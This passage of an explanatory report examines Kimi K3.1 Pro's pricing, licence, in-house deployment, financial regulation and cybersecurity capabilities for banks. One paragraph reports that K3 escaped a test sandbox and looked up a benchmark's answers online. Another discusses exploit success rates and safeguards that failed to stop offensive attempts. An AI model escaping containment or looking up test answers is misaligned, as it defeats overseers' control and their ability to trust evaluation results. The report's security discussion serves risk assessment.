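|---|---|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro | $0.20 | $0.06 | $0.30 | $0.56 |
| K3 | $0.30 | $0.09 | $0.45 | $0.84 |
| K3.1 Pro Highspeed | $0.40 | $0.06 | $0.60 | $1.06 |

Without the discount for cached text, the task would cost $1.10 on K3.1 Pro. The discount matters more when the agent works in many small steps. If it reads the same 100,000 tokens in 50 portions, the repeated text grows to 2.45 million tokens and the total rises to $0.99. Highspeed would then cost about $1.49, roughly the same as K3, because most of the tokens are cached.

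The actual bill may be a little higher than $0.56, which leaves out a separate charge for storing text in the cache. Moonshot AI's billing rules apply this charge to K3-series models, with different rates for five minutes and an hour of storage. If an analyst pauses long enough for the stored text to expire, the next request has to process all 100,000 tokens again, for $0.20 instead of $0.02.

Kimi app users pay for a membership with usage limits instead. 宋思杭 describes a Reddit user who asked K3.1 Pro for a simple 3D game demo and used up a five-hour allowance in about ten minutes without getting a result. A valuation with hundreds of steps could also use up the allowance before it finishes.

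### Why the price per token can mislead

According to The Decoder, K3 generated about 132 million tokens to complete nine evaluations, while its predecessor K2.6 generated about 166 million. K3 was probably still more expensive per task in most cases, because each token cost so much more.

The effort setting can make an even bigger difference. In *Kimi K3 released*, ndurner compares what the programmer Simon Willison paid for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. K3 at maximum effort cost 25 cents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost less than half as much at medium effort (10.55 cents) but almost twice as much at maximum (48.55 cents).

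K3.1 Pro has low, medium and maximum settings. Moonshot ran its published tests at maximum, so a buyer who wants those scores should budget for that setting. If the maximum setting made the model write 120,000 tokens instead of 30,000 in the research task, the cost would rise from $0.56 to $1.46.

### What rivals charge

On launch day, K3.1 Pro cost the same per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon cost the same as K3.1 Pro until 30 November and has cost twice as much since. The Flash models from DeepSeek and MiniMax are in a different price range.

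The last column below shows what the research task would cost if every model used the same number of tokens and no provider discounted cached text.

| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | Research task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.08 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.08 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, peak | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.16 |
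| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 | $10 | $1.10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 October | $2 | $10 | $1.10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon since 30 November | $4 | $20 | $2.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $2.20 |

OpenAI may have since undercut Moonshot. PYMNTS reported on 29 October that OpenAI had halved the price of its mid-tier model. If that model was GPT-6.1 Sol, it now costs $1 for input and $5 for output, half as much as K3.1 Pro.

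宋思杭 calculates that a million input tokens plus a million output tokens cost 16 times as much on K3.1 Pro as on the two Flash models, or eight times as much as on DeepSeek at peak hours. She adds that equal token counts don't mean equal work, and that the higher price may be worth paying if K3.1 Pro saves people from redoing the task.

K3.1 Pro costs $1.02 more per task than a Flash model, but a small drop in failures can cover the difference. If an analyst's time costs $1 a minute and a failed task takes 30 minutes to fix, K3.1 Pro breaks even when it fails 3.4 fewer times per 100 tasks. On OfficeQA Pro v2, DeepSeek's model scored 40.4% in Moonshot's comparison, 24 points below K3.1 Pro, according to PyTorchKR. A gap that large would save about $7 of an analyst's time per task.

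That calculation applies to hard tasks. Both models can probably fetch a share price or convert a table correctly, and the Flash model would do it for about a fourteenth of the price. A firm could use a Flash model for routine lookups and K3.1 Pro for valuations. It should run them in separate sessions, given Moonshot's warning about switching to K3 partway through.

### What the licence permits

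Moonshot's open weights come with conditions. Its download page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists a separate licence for K3.1 Pro, called "kimi-k3.1-pro". The licence Moonshot wrote for K3 in July suggests which terms the company prefers, but a bank should check the K3.1 Pro licence before relying on any of them.

The K3 licence lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the model free of charge, with two main restrictions for large companies:

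- **Selling access to the model.** A company that lets outsiders run or fine-tune the model with real control over the inputs needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if the company and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. The limit applies to their total revenue, not just revenue from the model.
- **Showing the name.** A commercial product must display "Kimi K3" prominently if it has more than 100 million monthly users or brings in more than $20 million a month.

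Neither restriction applies to internal use, but the licence excludes from this any use that gives outsiders the model's outputs. An analyst who uses K3 to prepare for a meeting with colleagues is clearly exempt. A broker that sends K3's research notes to clients probably isn't, and it may have to display the model's name if its research service earns more than $20 million a month. Almost any large bank would also exceed the revenue limit for selling access, so it would need Moonshot's agreement before offering clients an open-ended connection to the model. A fixed feature, such as a button that summarises a portfolio, would not count as selling access.

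Moonshot's licence terms have become stricter. The K2 licence of July 2025 only added the display rule to a standard open-source licence, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). The rule on selling access mainly affects cloud companies that could otherwise host Kimi without paying Moonshot. In September, China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reported that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host the model for a share of the revenue.

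The K3 licence also excludes any warranty for the model and its outputs. If K3 misreads a company's debt and a client loses money on the resulting advice, the bank can't expect Moonshot to pay.

### Running the model in-house

K3.1 Pro is far too big for an ordinary computer. At two bytes per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes. 问舟 estimates that they would still take up 1.4 terabytes if compressed to half a byte each. A consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold about 2% of the compressed model. Each new token may use different experts, so the whole model has to stay in fast memory.

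Dell's catalogue on Hugging Face lists K3 as compatible with its XE9780 servers with Nvidia B300 chips. Eight of these chips have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. The K3 download takes up 1.56 terabytes, which in theory leaves room for about two dozen sessions of a million tokens each. Firms in China can also use domestic hardware. TechNode reported that Huawei had announced support for K3.1 Pro on its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems.

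A bank is unlikely to save money this way unless it uses the model heavily. If the server, electricity and technical staff cost $500,000 a year, the same money would pay for about 890,000 research tasks through Moonshot's API at $0.56 each, or about 3,600 every working day. A bank with 200 analysts would break even only if each ran about 18 tasks a day.

Confidentiality is a better reason to run the model in-house. Analysts can then give it a client's forecasts and draft terms without sending them to Moonshot. Requests to outside databases could still reveal a secret takeover, so the bank would have to download the data in bulk beforehand or request data on many other companies along with the target.

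An in-house model also stays the same until the bank replaces it, whereas Moonshot can update or withdraw a hosted one. The bank can test one version on its own filings, record the error rate and know that the result still applies next month. But the bank doesn't get improvements automatically, and Moonshot replaced K3 as its flagship after only 99 days.

The bank has to supply everything else, including data connections, compliance checks and a compatible harness. Loading K3.1 Pro with Hugging Face's standard instructions runs code supplied with the model, so the bank's security team should read that code first.

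The agent also needs limits on what it can access. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 escaped from a test sandbox in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online. An agent that did something similar inside a bank could open files the analyst had no permission to see. A bank that runs the model itself does all the work of preventing this, which it would share with the supplier if it used a hosted model.

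### Rules for financial firms

US and Chinese financial rules apply to a research note whether a person or a model drafted it. FINRA, the organisation that oversees American brokers, told its members in 2024 that its existing rules apply when they use generative AI. A broker that uses K3.1 Pro therefore has to supervise its work and keep the same records as for any other research.

The analyst also remains personally responsible. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s Regulation Analyst Certification requires analysts who publish a report to certify that it accurately reflects their own views. An analyst would struggle to certify this honestly for a growth rate that the model generated and nobody examined. China similarly requires securities research reports to name a registered analyst.

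Rules on personal data affect the choice between a hosted and an in-house model. The SEC's Regulation S-P requires brokers and investment advisers to protect customers' information and oversee the service providers that handle it, so a broker that sends client files to a hosted model has to check the host's safeguards. China's Personal Information Protection Law sets conditions for sending personal information abroad, which gives a Chinese bank one reason to prefer a model it can run in China.

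China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that use the technology only internally. A bank's research agent for its own staff would normally be exempt, but a chatbot for its customers would not.

American firms also face a political risk. Constantin reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. If Washington later restricted business with Moonshot, a bank that used the API could suddenly lose access. A bank that ran the weights itself would still have them, but its lawyers would have to decide whether it could keep using them.

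### The security data Moonshot removed

People who want to misuse open weights can also download them, and Moonshot can't recall those copies. Before publishing K3.1 Pro, the company tried to make the model less capable of attacking computer systems.

Moonshot had noticed this ability growing as it increased post-training. According to Maier, it traced the growth to security material in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the training of the released version and kept ordinary programming tasks.

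The company then compared two versions on an internal test of exploiting recently disclosed software flaws, with three attempts at each task. The version trained with the security data succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, the released version on 81.0%, and K3 on 33.3%.

Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But without the removal, the score would have risen 57.2 percentage points from K3's, and the removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Training on general programming apparently teaches much of the same skill, so Moonshot probably couldn't have removed much more data without making the model worse at the coding it sells.

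Moonshot argues that releasing the weights should not extend what AI can do in an attack, because K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that the release helps defenders, for example when they check old programs that rarely get a security review. Banks have many such programs, and could use an in-house model to examine them without sending the code outside the bank.

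Maier takes this argument seriously, but objects that 81% is a high success rate for a model that anyone can download, and that outsiders can't check a comparison based on an internal test. Independent results also give reason to doubt that the release added little to what was already freely available. K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash (85.7%) on Moonshot's test, but Franzen reports that it scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index of cybersecurity ability, with 64% against 57% for V4.1 Flash-1017.

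The US standards agency NIST tested K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 didn't complete a full attack on any of them, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20, TechInformed reports. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards. They also found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive work. Its limited ability was therefore the best protection against misuse, and K3.1 Pro is much more capable.

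The release therefore increases a bank's security risk even if the bank never uses Kimi. Attackers can use the same weights without a supplier watching for suspicious requests, so the bank has less time to fix known flaws in its software.

### Why Moonshot wants finance customers

Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, rose from $200 million in April to $300 million in June, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). 宋思杭 cites a Bloomberg report that it had passed $1 billion by August and could exceed $2 billion by the end of the year.

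The company is also preparing to sell shares. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* reports that Moonshot first had to unwind a corporate structure with an overseas holding company. China Money Network reports that it aims to raise $3 billion. At the reported valuation of about $50 billion, investors would be paying some 50 times August's annual recurring revenue, so they would need to expect fast sales growth to continue.

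Moonshot earns more abroad than in China, and 宋思杭 sees its focus on coding, 3D modelling and finance as an attempt to win customers who already pay for the leading American models. Brokers have similarly argued that finance brings in customers who pay more.

Token sales alone won't make finance a large business for Moonshot, though. An analyst who runs 20 research tasks a day at $0.56 each would spend about $2,800 a year. Ten thousand such analysts would bring in $28 million, less than 3% of the annual recurring revenue reported for August. For finance to matter much to investors, Moonshot would have to sell banks something more expensive, such as enterprise subscriptions, data connections or the compliance gateway.

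The listing also makes some of the finance industry's support for Kimi harder to interpret. China Money Network reports that CICC, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank are working on the share sale. Moonshot cites CICC's use of its finance tools as evidence of demand, but CICC's role in the sale gives it a reason to want the company to look successful.
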